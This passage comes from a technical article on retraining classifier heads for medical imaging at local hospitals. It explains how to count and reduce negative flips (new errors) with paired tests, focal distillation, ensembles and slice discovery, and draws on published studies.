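Class frequency alone probably doesn't explain the pattern, because Nomiya and colleagues weighted the loss to give each class equal influence. The variety of the training images may matter more. Sendai had 840 images of high-grade dysplasia and 118 of deeply invasive cancer, while Hirosaki had 126 and 36. The local models gained most on low-grade dysplasia, the class for which Hirosaki had far more lesions than Sendai, 257 against 53. Superficially invasive cancer doesn't fit this explanation, because its recall rose even though Hirosaki had fewer lesions and images of it.

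The two hospitals' images differed even though both used the same models of endoscope. For example, 21% of Sendai's images were highly magnified, compared with about 1% of Hirosaki's.

### Retraining that did little harm

Local retraining doesn't always make one group worse. In *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology* (2022), Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues adapted a network that finds breast cancer in lymph nodes. The network had been trained on sentinel nodes, the first nodes that drain the tumour, from five Dutch hospitals. They tested it in Linköping, Sweden, on sentinel nodes and on nodes from axillary dissections, in which surgeons remove as many nodes as possible from the armpit.

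The researchers tried several ways of retraining and chose one that trained all layers on 271 of the earlier slides and 118 local ones. For axillary nodes, AUROC rose significantly, from 0.898 to 1.000. For local sentinel nodes, it rose from 0.929 to 0.972, but not significantly. On 259 further axillary slides without cancer, false detections fell from 9,088 to 327.

Jarkman and colleagues also tested the new network on the two Dutch datasets. AUROC rose from 0.969 to 0.981 on one and fell from 0.997 to 0.976 on the other. On the second dataset, a score for finding individual tumour areas also fell, from 0.967 to 0.910, but only ten of the test slides contained cancer. The retrained network kept most of its old performance, but its training data included the old training slides. The researchers also tried continuing from the old network with local slides alone, which is closer to the usual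 situation, but did not report the results in the main article.

In *Impact of localized fine tuning in the performance of segmentation and classification* (2023), Cai, Guo and colleagues replaced half of the old training data with local scans and retrained a network to tell malignant lung nodules from benign ones. They do not mention freezing any layers. At one hospital, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 81.3%. The network recognized more of the malignant nodules (84.9%, up from 76.7%) but fewer of the benign ones (73.0%, down from 77.2%). The drop for benign nodules was not significant and amounts to about seven of 158. At the other hospital, both recognition rates rose. Cai and colleagues did not test the retrained networks on the public dataset used to train the original network.

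Local retraining can also help models that have no backbone. Van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, predicted infections after surgery with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They built a model at one hospital and retrained it separately on the records of two others. For infections within 30 days, AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.82 at one and from 0.85 to 0.91 at the other, and calibration also improved.

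This study reports detailed results for subgroups, including by age, sex, type of surgery and urgency, but only for the final models. These results can show that a model performs badly on a subgroup after retraining, but not whether it performed better on that subgroup before.

### Old sites, rare classes and overlapping patches

The designs differ in ways that matter more for forgetting than the size of the reported gain:

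| Study | What trains | Starting point | Retraining data | Old site tested again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumari and colleagues | Five-layer head | Previous centre's head | New centre only | Yes |
| Subasri and colleagues | Final layer | Model pretrained on several hospitals | Target hospitals | Yes |
| Chai and colleagues | Classifier on frozen backbone | New classifier | Old site plus 121 slides | Yes |
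| Nomiya and colleagues | All layers | ImageNet weights | New site only | No |
| Jarkman and colleagues | All layers | Apparently random weights | Old and new sites | Yes |
| Cai and colleagues | Apparently all layers | Not clear | Half old, half new | No |
| van der Meijden and colleagues | All decision trees | New model | New site only | No result in the main article |

Data from the old site is useful for testing even if a hospital reasonably cares only about its own patients, because it includes cases that are rare locally. If a retrained model gets worse at detecting free air under the diaphragm in that data, it will probably also do worse on the next local patient who has it, and the local test set may contain too few such patients to reveal the decline.

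The colorectal study's evidence about cancer is also limited, because its 6,234 patches of deeply invasive cancer came from only eight lesions. If each lesion had contributed the same number of patches, recall would fall by 12.5 points if the model went from classifying all of one lesion's patches correctly to classifying none correctly. That is close to the observed drop of 14.1 points. The 26-point drop for high-grade dysplasia is much more convincing because it comes from 126 lesions.

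Patches from one lesion are not independent cases. In the colorectal study, each patch was 128 pixels wide and the next one started 32 pixels further along, so neighbouring patches shared three quarters of their area. If the 6,234 patches were independent, the margin of error for a recall of 16% would be about one percentage point. If there were eight lesions and the model got each one either entirely right or entirely wrong, the margin would be about 25 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, and the patch count alone isn't enough to determine it.

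Overlap can also make a test far too easy. When Sendai's developers first tested their models at their own hospital, they divided the data by patch, so almost identical pieces of the same lesion could appear in both the training and the test data. Recall was at least 97% for every class, but because of the possible overlap, Nomiya and colleagues did not use those figures to measure how much accuracy the models lost at Hirosaki. They split the data for their own models by lesion but not by patient, so two lesions from one person could still end up on opposite sides of the split.

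## Counting new errors with paired comparisons

To count the new errors a retrained head makes, a hospital has to run the old and new heads on the same labelled cases and compare their predictions case by case.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose the hospital has 2,000 labelled scans that neither head trained on. It sorts them by which heads got them right:

| | New head right | New head wrong | Total |
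|---|---|---|---|
| Old head right | 1,700 | 60 | 1,760 |
| Old head wrong | 90 | 150 | 240 |
| Total | 1,790 | 210 | 2,000 |

Accuracy rises from 88.0% to 89.5%. There are 90 positive flips and 60 negative ones. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases, here 60/2,000 or 3%. The positive flip rate is 4.5%. Both accuracies include the 1,700 scans that both heads get right, so these drop out of the difference:

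new accuracy − old accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, derive the same result for forgetting. If the previous model was the best so far on an old task, forgetting after an update equals the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. Zero forgetting can therefore mean no flips, or equal numbers in each direction, even hundreds.

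Published rates use different denominators. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 60/1,760, or 3.4%, here. The gap between the two definitions is larger when the old model is less accurate. If it got only 30% of cases right, an NFR of 3% when dividing by all cases would be 10% when dividing by the cases it got right.

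The most cited work on the measure is by Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, who also define a relative version:

relative NFR = NFR / (old accuracy × new error rate)

The denominator of the relative NFR is the NFR that two models with these accuracies would have if their errors were independent. In the example it is 0.88 × 0.105, or 9.2%, so the relative NFR is about 32%. Dividing by it makes updates with different accuracies easier to compare, since a more accurate new model has fewer errors that could be negative flips.

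Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the validation images. Because the networks were equally accurate, positive and negative flips must balance, so replacing one with the other would cause about 5.2% negative flips without changing accuracy. That gives a relative NFR of about 31%, close to the 30.5% Yan and colleagues measured for two smaller ResNet-18 networks. Going from AlexNet, a much older network, to ResNet-152 greatly reduced the error rate but still caused about 3% negative flips.

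### Flips from random seeds and flips from the data

The two ResNet-152 networks differ because training a deep network can produce many different sets of weights with nearly the same loss. Networks can differ even when they start from the same pretrained backbone. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of a pretrained network twice on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, the second version had 7.8% negative flips relative to the first.

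With a linear head on frozen features, however, flips from seeds should vanish. The head's cross-entropy loss is convex, and adding a penalty on the squares of the weights, including b, makes it strictly convex. This means that averaging the weights of two different heads always gives a lower loss than the average of their two losses. If two different heads tied for the lowest loss, their average would have a lower one still, which is impossible. There is therefore exactly one best head for a given dataset and penalty, and training ends at that head whatever the seed.

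This holds only if training runs until the loss stops falling and the feature vectors are the same in every run, which they would not be with dropout or random crops. Without a penalty, there may be no single best head, particularly when there are more features than cases.

Few studies have counted flips between such heads, but *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports a related measurement. When linear probes were trained 100 times with different seeds on networks that had learned the board game Othello, the standard deviation of the error rate was only 0.04 to 0.08 percentage points. That fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since equal numbers of flips in each direction would leave the error rate unchanged.

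*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), however, found that linear heads on CLIP features disagreed noticeably on unfamiliar images when only their random starting weights differed. A likely reason is that gradient descent moves each row of W only along the feature vectors of training cases. The random components in other directions remain unless weight decay removes them, and the features of unfamiliar images may have large values in those directions. Starting every run from the old head, or from zero, avoids this source of flips.

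The choice of penalty can also reintroduce variation. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), all 840 fits of penalized linear heads to frozen features of brain recordings converged, but the penalty strengths that did best on validation data varied by a factor of a million across the 120 selected heads. This range shows how much a developer could change the head by choosing a new penalty at each update, but it doesn't measure the effect of seeds, because the heads came from different features and data splits.

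Flips caused by the training data remain even if the optimizer works perfectly. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured them on nine chemistry datasets. They drew random samples with replacement from one training set, trained a classifier on each, and compared the classifiers in pairs. Accuracy within a pair differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but the two classifiers gave different labels to 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. In a two-class task, about half of those changes would be negative flips.

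Their classifiers were small networks with two hidden layers, trained on fixed descriptions of molecules, so random starting weights also contributed to the changes. Two samples drawn this way share only about 40% of the original cases, whereas a hospital that adds a few hundred scans to a large training set changes it much less. The percentages are therefore not estimates for a linear head. But averaging five networks trained on the same sample did not consistently reduce the changes, while averaging five trained on different samples cut them by 40% to 54% on every dataset. This suggests that differences in the data caused most of the changes, rather than the random starting weights.

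### McNemar's test

With 90 positive and 60 negative flips, the new head looks better, but chance could have produced some of the difference. McNemar's test uses only the 150 scans on which one head was right and the other wrong. If the heads were equally accurate in the long run, each of these scans would be equally likely to favour either head, so the expected split would be 75 to 75. The test statistic is

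(positive flips − negative flips)² / (positive flips + negative flips) = 30² / 150 = 6.0

If the two heads were equally accurate, a value this large would occur with a probability of about 0.014, so the evidence that overall accuracy has improved is fairly good. A test that treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of 2,000 scans would give a p-value of about 0.13, because it would not account for both heads being tested on the same scans.

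The test concerns the balance of flips and not their number. Each row of this table describes an update that raises accuracy from 88.0% to 89.5% on 2,000 scans:

| Positive flips | Negative flips | NFR | Test statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 30.0 | below 0.001 |
| 90 | 60 | 3.0% | 6.0 | 0.014 |
| 180 | 150 | 7.5% | 2.7 | 0.10 |

The 60 new errors in the second row still matter even though the result is significant. A non-significant result, as in the third row, can occur when many predictions have changed. A report on an update should therefore give the p-value and both flip counts.

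When there are few flips, an exact version of the test is safer. Suppose a hospital chose 20 slices in advance, and one of them, scans from portable machines, shows 14 negative flips and 4 positive ones. The p-value is about 0.031, the chance that 18 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly in either direction. That would usually count as significant if this were the only slice tested. With 20 slices and no real change in any of them, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 can be as high as 64% if the slices are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so p must be below 0.0025. With 18 flips, that requires a split of at least 16 to 2.

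A difference that isn't significant after the correction doesn't show that the new head is as good as the old one on portable scans. The new head misclassifies fourteen scans that the old head classified correctly, and the hospital can examine each of them. It can also collect new portable scans and repeat the test on those alone, without correcting for the other 19 slices. If the hospital hasn't chosen its slices in advance and has to search for them, chance findings are even more likely.

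McNemar's test assumes independent cases, so the p-value will usually be too small if some patients have several scans. A better method is to draw patients at random with replacement, compute the flip rates from all their scans, and repeat this a few thousand times to get a confidence interval.

### How many cases are enough

If an update causes negative flips at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.5%, this falls below 5% at

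n = log 0.05 / log 0.995 ≈ 598

If the flip rate is 0.5%, a test set needs about 598 cases for a 95% chance of containing at least one flip. A hospital that finds no flips in 598 cases can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.5%. When no flips are found in n cases, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 cases.

These numbers apply separately to each class or slice that matters. If the new head loses 10% of free air scans, the hospital needs 29 such scans for a 95% chance of catching at least one loss. With ten scans, the chance is 65%.

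It is also easier to see a flip than to show that a class has got worse. In the first example, the old head caught eight of ten free air scans and the new head caught four. Even if the new head lost four scans and gained none, the exact p-value would be 0.125. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six flips, even if they all go in the same direction. For a rare and dangerous finding, a hospital should look into the losses without waiting for statistical significance.

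### Focal distillation

Keeping the old head avoids all negative flips, for an NFR of zero, but fixes no errors. Remedies therefore try to keep the old model's correct answers while letting its other answers change. Giving more weight in training to cases the old model got right is not enough. When Yan and colleagues tried this while training all layers, the NFR fell only from 6.44% to 5.72% on ImageNet and rose from 7.77% to 11.07% on iNaturalist.

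Their own method, focal distillation, also uses the old model's logits. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ [α + β · c(x)] · ½ |z_new(x) − z_old(x)|²

The sum runs over the training cases, z is the vector of logits, and c(x) is 1 if the old model got case x right and 0 otherwise. The penalty is proportional to α for a case the old model got wrong and to α + β for a case it got right.

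In the toy example from the start, retraining changed the logits of a free air scan from (2, 1, 3) to (3.2, 1, 2.4). Half the squared distance between them is ½ (1.2² + 0.6²) = 0.9. The old head had classified this scan correctly, so with λ = 1, α = 1 and β = 5 the penalty is (1 + 5) × 0.9 = 5.4. If the old head had been wrong, the penalty would have been 0.9.

Yan and colleagues trained a second ResNet-18 on ImageNet with various settings:

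| α | β | New error rate (%) | NFR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.29 | 6.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 31.52 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 31.12 | 3.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 30.59 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55 | 6.94 |

The best setting cut negative flips by almost two thirds and raised the error rate by about 0.2 points. Matching only the cases the old model got right (second row) reduced negative flips much less. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model can reproduce the old one's correct answers only by learning its behaviour from all the samples.

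The method also works when only the head is trained, and it can even protect classes absent from the local scans. Suppose training starts from the old head and uses plain gradient descent. Each row of W then changes only by a linear combination of the local feature vectors. If the new logits matched the old ones on every local scan, that change would also be orthogonal to all those vectors, so it would have to be zero. The penalty therefore pulls every row back towards its old values, including the row for free air, even if no local scan shows free air. A head that starts from random weights doesn't have this protection.

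Ghiani and colleagues ran the closest test of a linear classifier that keeps the same labels. Their features record whether an Android app has particular characteristics, and stay fixed during training. They trained a linear classifier on these features to detect malware, then continued training it on each new three-month batch of apps. On average, 6.13% of malware samples went from detected to missed at each update. Focal distillation reduced this to 1.71%, below the 2.38% for a classifier that also continued training on all the earlier data. The F1 score rose from 80.7% to 85.6%.

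NFR can also fall while the detector gets worse. On another malware dataset, Ghiani and colleagues trained a small network on fixed features. Focal distillation cut negative flips on malware from 2.92% to 1.75%, but the share of malware detected also fell, from 84.9% to 81.3%. The more conservative updates lost fewer old detections but evidently gained fewer new ones, so a developer needs to count positive flips too.

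### Ensembles

Averaging several models removes some of the random differences between training runs. When Yan and colleagues used averages of 16 ResNet-18 networks for both the old and the new model, the NFR fell to 1.70% and accuracy improved by about four points, but each prediction then required running 16 networks.

Linear heads on a shared frozen backbone don't have this drawback. The average of their logits is

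(average W) f(x) + (average b)

which is itself a single linear head. A hospital could train five heads on different random samples of its scans, average their weights and use the result at no extra cost per scan. Training them on the same scans with different seeds would achieve little, since all five should converge to the same head. Averaging makes the new head depend less on which local scans happen to be in the training set. It doesn't keep the head close to the vendor's, so it won't prevent flips caused by a real difference between the vendor's data and the hospital's.

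### Preserving margins when classes are added

New classes create a different problem because they compete with the old ones for every case. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) addresses this by increasing the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. A case with a small margin flips easily. During training, the method adds a constant k to the logits of all new classes before the softmax. The old classes have to overcome this addition, so they learn larger margins. The method removes the constant at test time.

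On its own, this makes the model worse at the new classes. Ricci and colleagues therefore add focal distillation from two models, the old one and a separate new one trained on all classes without the handicap. They trained all layers of a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet classes, then trained a new ResNet-18 on all 1,000. The NFR on the old classes was 9.15% with no remedy and 6.02% with the full method. The constant alone gave 7.71%, and focal distillation from the old model alone gave 7.55%.

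They also ran a test in which only the last layer was trained, on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The old head covered 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and the new one all 100. Half the test images belong to the new classes, so their error rate follows from the other two:

| How the new head was trained | Error, old classes (%) | Error, all classes (%) | Error, new classes (%) | NFR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
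| No remedy | 19.44 | 19.60 | 19.76 | 7.08 |
| Focal distillation | 19.50 | 19.59 | 19.68 | 6.58 |
| Distillation from an ensemble | 17.13 | 19.54 | 21.95 | 4.97 |
| Margin-preserving training | 15.16 | 19.51 | 23.86 | 3.26 |

Focal distillation hardly helps here. The old head's error rate on its 50 classes was 13.28%, so without a remedy the error on those classes rose by 6.16 points. Since 7.08% of predictions were negative flips, only about 0.9% can have been positive flips. Almost all the change went in one direction, as expected when 50 new classes compete for the same images, whereas random differences between runs would have produced flips in both directions. Focal distillation also helped little when Yan and colleagues trained all layers and went from 500 to 1,000 ImageNet classes, lowering the NFR only from 8.05% to 7.07% at best.

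Margin-preserving training more than halves the negative flips, but it shifts much of the error to the new classes, where error rises by about four points. The error over all classes stays almost the same, so it doesn't show this shift.

A developer can add the handicap to a linear head without retraining, by training the head normally and then subtracting k from the new classes' entries in b. If b has no penalty, this gives the same W and b as training with k added to the new classes' logits. It is equivalent to adding a constant γ to the logits of absent classes, as Mai and colleagues do. The distillation terms must be applied during training, and they have their full effect only with data from the old classes.

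### Flips in language model updates

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) measured negative flips when all layers of BERT-base were fine-tuned on standard language tasks. On four of these tasks, changing only the random seed produced negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of cases, while average accuracy moved by less than one point. Averaged over seven tasks, the NFR was 4.3%. Distillation from the old model lowered it to 3.0%, and a majority vote of five models lowered it to 1.9%. Voting removes random variation but does not align two different models, and when the update went from BERT-base to the larger BERT-large, distillation had the lower NFR, at 2.9% compared with 3.6% for the vote.

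*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports the same result for tasks where the output is a structure instead of a single label. Changing the seed or another small training setting caused a negative flip rate (NFR) of at least 1.55%, and in some updates the old model got about three in ten of the new model's errors right.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied how replacing the base model affects a fine-tuned model. They trained LoRA adapters for the same task on Llama 1 and then on Llama 2. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%. But 10.27% of the answers changed from right to wrong (negative flips), so about 10.4% must have changed from wrong to right.

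To reduce the flips, Echterhoff and colleagues trained the Llama 2 adapter further. They trained it to imitate the old model where it predicted the next token incorrectly, and the new model where it predicted the token correctly. The NFR fell to 6.10%, a cut of about 40%. But accuracy also rose to 79.53%, and a more accurate model has fewer negative flips anyway. The relative NFR, which allows for this, fell from 52% to 41%, so compatibility with the old model improved by about a fifth. The method did best when the old and new models were about equally accurate. When it was used for an update from Phi 1.5 to the clearly better Phi 2, the NFR on the same test rose slightly.

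If a developer could tell which answers had flipped, the old model could handle those cases. Sheng and Lu tried to predict flips in six updates of open models, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far the two models' probabilities differed. No signal worked best everywhere. On one multiple-choice test, low confidence predicted flips quite well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, but only among questions the old model had answered correctly. In practice nobody knows which those are, and over all questions the AUROC fell to about 0.6.

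Sheng and Lu also sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain in only one of the three updates they highlight, with three more of 164 programming problems solved (1.8 points). In the other two, reverting lost about as many correct answers from the new model as it recovered from the old one. A hospital choosing between its old and new heads would face the same difficulty.

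### Setting a budget for negative flips

Xie and colleagues suggest minimizing the ordinary loss while keeping the negative flip rate (NFR) below a chosen limit. They replace the limit with a distillation penalty because training can't optimize a count of flips directly.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, November 2026) applied a budget directly. The goal was to make Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which answers multiple-choice questions about images, choose "none of the above" when no other option is right. An existing method that retrains the model with LoRA lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by only 0.37 points, but this was the net result of 62 lost correct answers and 41 corrected ones among 5,626 test items.

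Zhang's alternative leaves the model frozen and trains a linear probe on its output to predict whether a question can be answered. If the probe's score is below a threshold, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above". Zhang chose the highest threshold that kept lost answers within the budget on a separate calibration set.

| Threshold | Correct answers lost | Unanswerable questions handled correctly (%) |
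|---|---|---|
| Frozen model without the probe | – | 54.63 |
| Budget of 0% | 0 | 61.94 |
| Budget of 0.5% | 8 | 74.05 |
| Budget of 1% | 70 | 82.90 |
| Probe's default threshold | 298 | 92.16 |

The same probe lost between 0 and 298 correct answers depending only on its threshold. With a budget of 1%, the loss on the test set was 1.24%, so the budget doesn't guarantee a limit on new data. On another 912 ordinary items from new images, the 0% and 0.5% settings lost no correct answers. Zhang's system can't correct a wrong answer to an ordinary question, so its accuracy on ordinary questions can only stay the same or fall.

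A hospital with an old and a new head could use a budget similarly. It would keep the old head's prediction unless the new head preferred another label by more than some threshold, and choose the lowest threshold that kept negative flips on calibration scans within the budget. This would still allow positive flips. The calibration scans would have to include enough rare findings, since a budget of 0.5% on 2,000 scans permits ten negative flips, and all ten could be on scans that show free air.

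### Harmless flips and wrong labels

A reasonable objection to counting flips is that many of them don't matter. Some cases are so ambiguous that either answer is defensible, and both models may be close to guessing. In others the label is wrong, and an apparent negative flip is a correction.

Doubtful cases explain some negative flips but not all of them. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tend to have high uncertainty, but uncertainty didn't clearly separate them from other cases. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) compared repeated training runs and found disagreement on both correctly and incorrectly classified images, with more on the incorrectly classified ones. In Sheng and Lu's tests, flips on multiple-choice questions were concentrated where the old model had been unsure, but the link was weaker for mathematics and weakest for programming.

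Wrong labels are easier to deal with because the hospital only has to check the cases that changed. Suppose the task is to say whether one disease is present, and radiologists reread all 150 changed scans without knowing which head gave which answer. They find wrong labels on 12 of the 60 negative flips and 6 of the 90 positive ones. The corrected counts are 54 negative and 96 positive flips, which raises the gain in accuracy from 1.5 points to 2.1. If they had checked only the negative flips, they would have overstated the gain as 2.7 points.

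The remaining flips can be weighted by what they cost. Suppose, going back to the original counts, that all 90 positive flips remove false alarms, while the 60 negative flips are 48 new false alarms and 12 new misses. If a miss is w times as bad as a false alarm, the update does more harm than good when

48 + 12w > 90

that is, when w is above 3.5. At the earlier ratio of nine to one, the new errors cost 156 and the corrections save 90, so the hospital should reject a head that is 1.5 points more accurate. It doesn't need to know the exact ratio for this, only whether a miss is more than three and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

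Ghiani and colleagues report negative flips separately for malware and harmless apps, so a reader can weight the two kinds of error differently. With a small network and no measures to reduce flips, 3.17% of malware samples and 0.48% of harmless apps flipped at each update on their main dataset. But harmless apps were nine times as numerous, so they accounted for about a third more negative flips than malware did.

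Retraining the head can also cause harm without changing the usual counts. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that a change from one wrong answer to another also matters, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. In medicine, the type of mistake can matter more than its familiarity. If the old head classified a deeply invasive cancer as superficial and the new head classifies it as background, neither flip rate changes, but the patient may go untreated. A table of old against new predictions for each true class shows such changes, and weighting each pair of true and predicted classes by its harm lets the hospital include them in the total.

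## Finding regressions in untested groups and after release

A hospital can count flips only on labeled scans, and only some of its scans are labeled. Because both heads use the same frozen backbone, the hospital can still compare them on the unlabeled scans, see where they differ, and decide which scans to label.

### Comparing two heads without labels

If the old and new heads cover the same classes, their logits for a scan x differ by exactly

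z_new(x) − z_old(x) = (W_new − W_old) f(x) + (b_new − b_old)

The right side of the formula doesn't depend on the correct label, so the hospital can compute the difference for every scan in its archive. With saved feature vectors, this takes a few seconds for 100,000 scans. The formula holds only if both heads receive the same features, so it would fail if, for example, the batch normalization averages drifted.

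A developer can sometimes find a regression from the weights alone. In the toy example from the start, the old head scored free air above normal whenever the first feature was larger than the second. Retraining changed the "normal" row to (0.9, 0.5) and the "free air" row to (0.8, 0). Both weights for "normal" are now larger than those for "free air", and features in networks like ResNet-18 can't be negative, so the new head can never score free air above normal. With 512 features, one row will rarely be larger than another in every entry, but the developer can still check for classes that the new head never predicts in the archive.

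To find the features behind a change, take the lead of class a over class c, meaning the gap between their logits. Retraining changes this lead by

Σ (Δw_aj − Δw_cj) f_j(x) + Δb_a − Δb_c

where Δ marks the new value minus the old one, and the sum runs over the features j. Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution, and averaging its size over the archive gives a ranking of the features. The weight changes alone can mislead, because a large change has little effect if the feature is nearly always zero. In the toy example, free air's lead over normal falls by 0.6 times the first feature, and the second feature contributes nothing.

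Features usually act together, so it also helps to look for directions in feature space that combine them. The developer can list the ten logit changes for every archived scan, subtract each scan's average change (which has no effect on softmax) and run a principal component analysis to find the main patterns. With ten classes, there are at most nine patterns, however many features there are. Each pattern corresponds to one direction, and a radiologist can look at the scans furthest along it to see what they share.

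If the vendor has shared the matrix R from a ridge fit, the hospital can measure how much the logits change on the vendor's old scans without having those scans. With the constant feature included, the average squared change in class c's logit over the vendor's n scans is Δw_cᵀ R Δw_c / n. A large value for free air is a good reason to ask the vendor for test cases.

### Choosing which scans to label

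The two heads can't have given the same answer on a negative flip, because one answer can't be both right and wrong. Every negative flip is therefore among the changed predictions, which means that

negative flip rate ≤ share of changed predictions

The same argument applies to positive flips. No case can be both a negative and a positive flip, so the sum of the two rates can't exceed the share of changed predictions either. With two classes, the sum equals that share, but with more classes it can be smaller because some changes replace one wrong answer with another.

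Suppose the heads disagree on 800 of 20,000 unlabelled scans. The negative flip rate on the archive is then at most 4%. To estimate the rate, a radiologist labels 200 of the 800, chosen at random, and finds 70 negative flips. The estimate is 4% × 70/200 = 1.4%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. If the radiologist had instead labelled 200 random scans from the whole archive, only about three would have been negative flips, and the margin would have been about 1.6 points. Reducing it to 0.3 points that way would take thousands of labels.

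Even when few predictions change overall, the losses can be concentrated in one finding. If the old head predicted free air on 250 scans and the new head does so on only 150 of them, the 100 scans that changed make up just 0.5% of the archive. A table of old against new predictions makes this loss obvious, and a radiologist should read all 100 scans.

The limit applies only to the predicted labels of scans in the archive. A new head can lower a scan's score for free air from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the predicted label, which matters if the hospital uses the scores to decide which scans a radiologist reads first.

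### Test sets to keep

The archive may contain few or no cases of some findings, so the hospital also needs labelled test sets that it keeps out of training and reuses at every update. One set should contain cases from the vendor's original task, stored as images or feature vectors, including every class that is absent from the local data.

Another useful set contains known hard cases, such as unusual anatomy, poor images and past mistakes. It also needs difficult cases that the old head got right, especially those it got right by a small margin, because negative flips can occur only on cases the old head got right.

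Behavioural tests check a model's predictions on particular inputs. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed three kinds in CheckList, a testing method for language models. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with an obvious answer. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one city's name with another in a product review. A directional test makes a change that should move the score in a known direction, such as adding a complaint to the review. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

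The same idea works for scans. An invariance test might add the printed letters that mark a portable X-ray, which should not affect whether the model reports free air. On a frozen backbone, such a test needs only the feature vectors before and after the change, f(x) and f(x′), because any head's logits change by

W (f(x′) − f(x))

The developer can store the difference between the two vectors and reuse it to test every later head without labeling any scans. If the letters change the new head's output much more than they changed the old one's, the new head has given weight to a spurious feature.

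### Groups that nobody has labelled

These test sets cover only the groups that someone has thought of. A model can do much worse on an unlabeled group within a class, a problem called hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues described it in medical imaging in 2020. In one of their examples, a classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.87 on a public set of chest X-rays. It scored 0.94 when the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, which treats the condition, but only 0.77 when they had no drain and most needed a diagnosis.

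Retraining the head on a hospital's own data could widen such a gap even if the backbone stays the same. If most of the collapsed lungs in that data come from patients with drains, the new head can gain accuracy by giving more weight to features that respond to drains.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered three ways to find hidden groups. Experts can list possible groups in advance and label the test cases by group, or they can look for patterns in the model's errors. Alternatively, an algorithm can cluster the cases. The first two methods take much expert time, so later research has concentrated on the third, called slice discovery.

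### Slice discovery step by step

The developer first turns each labelled test case into a vector, or embedding. The frozen backbone's feature vectors can serve as these embeddings, although a different network may capture other features of the test cases.

The next step is to group the cases so that errors, or in this case negative flips, end up together. Running an ordinary clustering method on the flipped cases is the simplest option. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in 2022, fits all the cases at once by maximizing

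Σᵢ log Σ_s P(s) P(eᵢ | s) [P(yᵢ | s) P(ŷᵢ | s)]^γ

where eᵢ is the embedding of case i, yᵢ its correct label, ŷᵢ the prediction and s a slice. Each slice has its own typical embedding, its own mix of labels and its own mix of predictions. When γ is 0, the slices contain similar images regardless of errors. When γ is large, they contain similar errors, but the images may have little in common. To search for regressions, a developer could replace the labels and predictions with a single variable that records whether the case is a negative flip.

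Suppose 60 of 2,000 scans are negative flips, and 12 of them fall in one cluster of 40 scans. The flip rate there is 30%, ten times the average. Someone then has to work out what the scans in the cluster share. Domino suggests descriptions automatically. It uses a network that places images and text in the same space, and looks for phrases close to the cluster. A hospital can also check its records. If 10 of the 12 flipped scans came from portable machines, which produce only 15% of all scans, "portable" is a plausible description.

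The last step is to test the description by counting flips in new portable scans. Testing the original cluster again would prove little, because the algorithm selected it for its high flip rate, and such clusters can arise by chance. If a developer divides 2,000 scans into 200 clusters of ten and flips occur at random at a rate of 3%, about seven clusters will have a flip rate of 20% or more.

### Searching patient records

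Slice discovery can also use patient records instead of image features. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, AFISP. The user chooses characteristics that might define a group, such as age, other illnesses and how the patient arrived. AFISP estimates the model's expected loss for patients with each combination of characteristics. It then finds the largest set of patients with the highest expected loss on which the model's performance falls below a chosen threshold. It learns simple rules that describe these patients and keeps the rules that define groups on which the model performs significantly below the threshold, after correcting for multiple tests.

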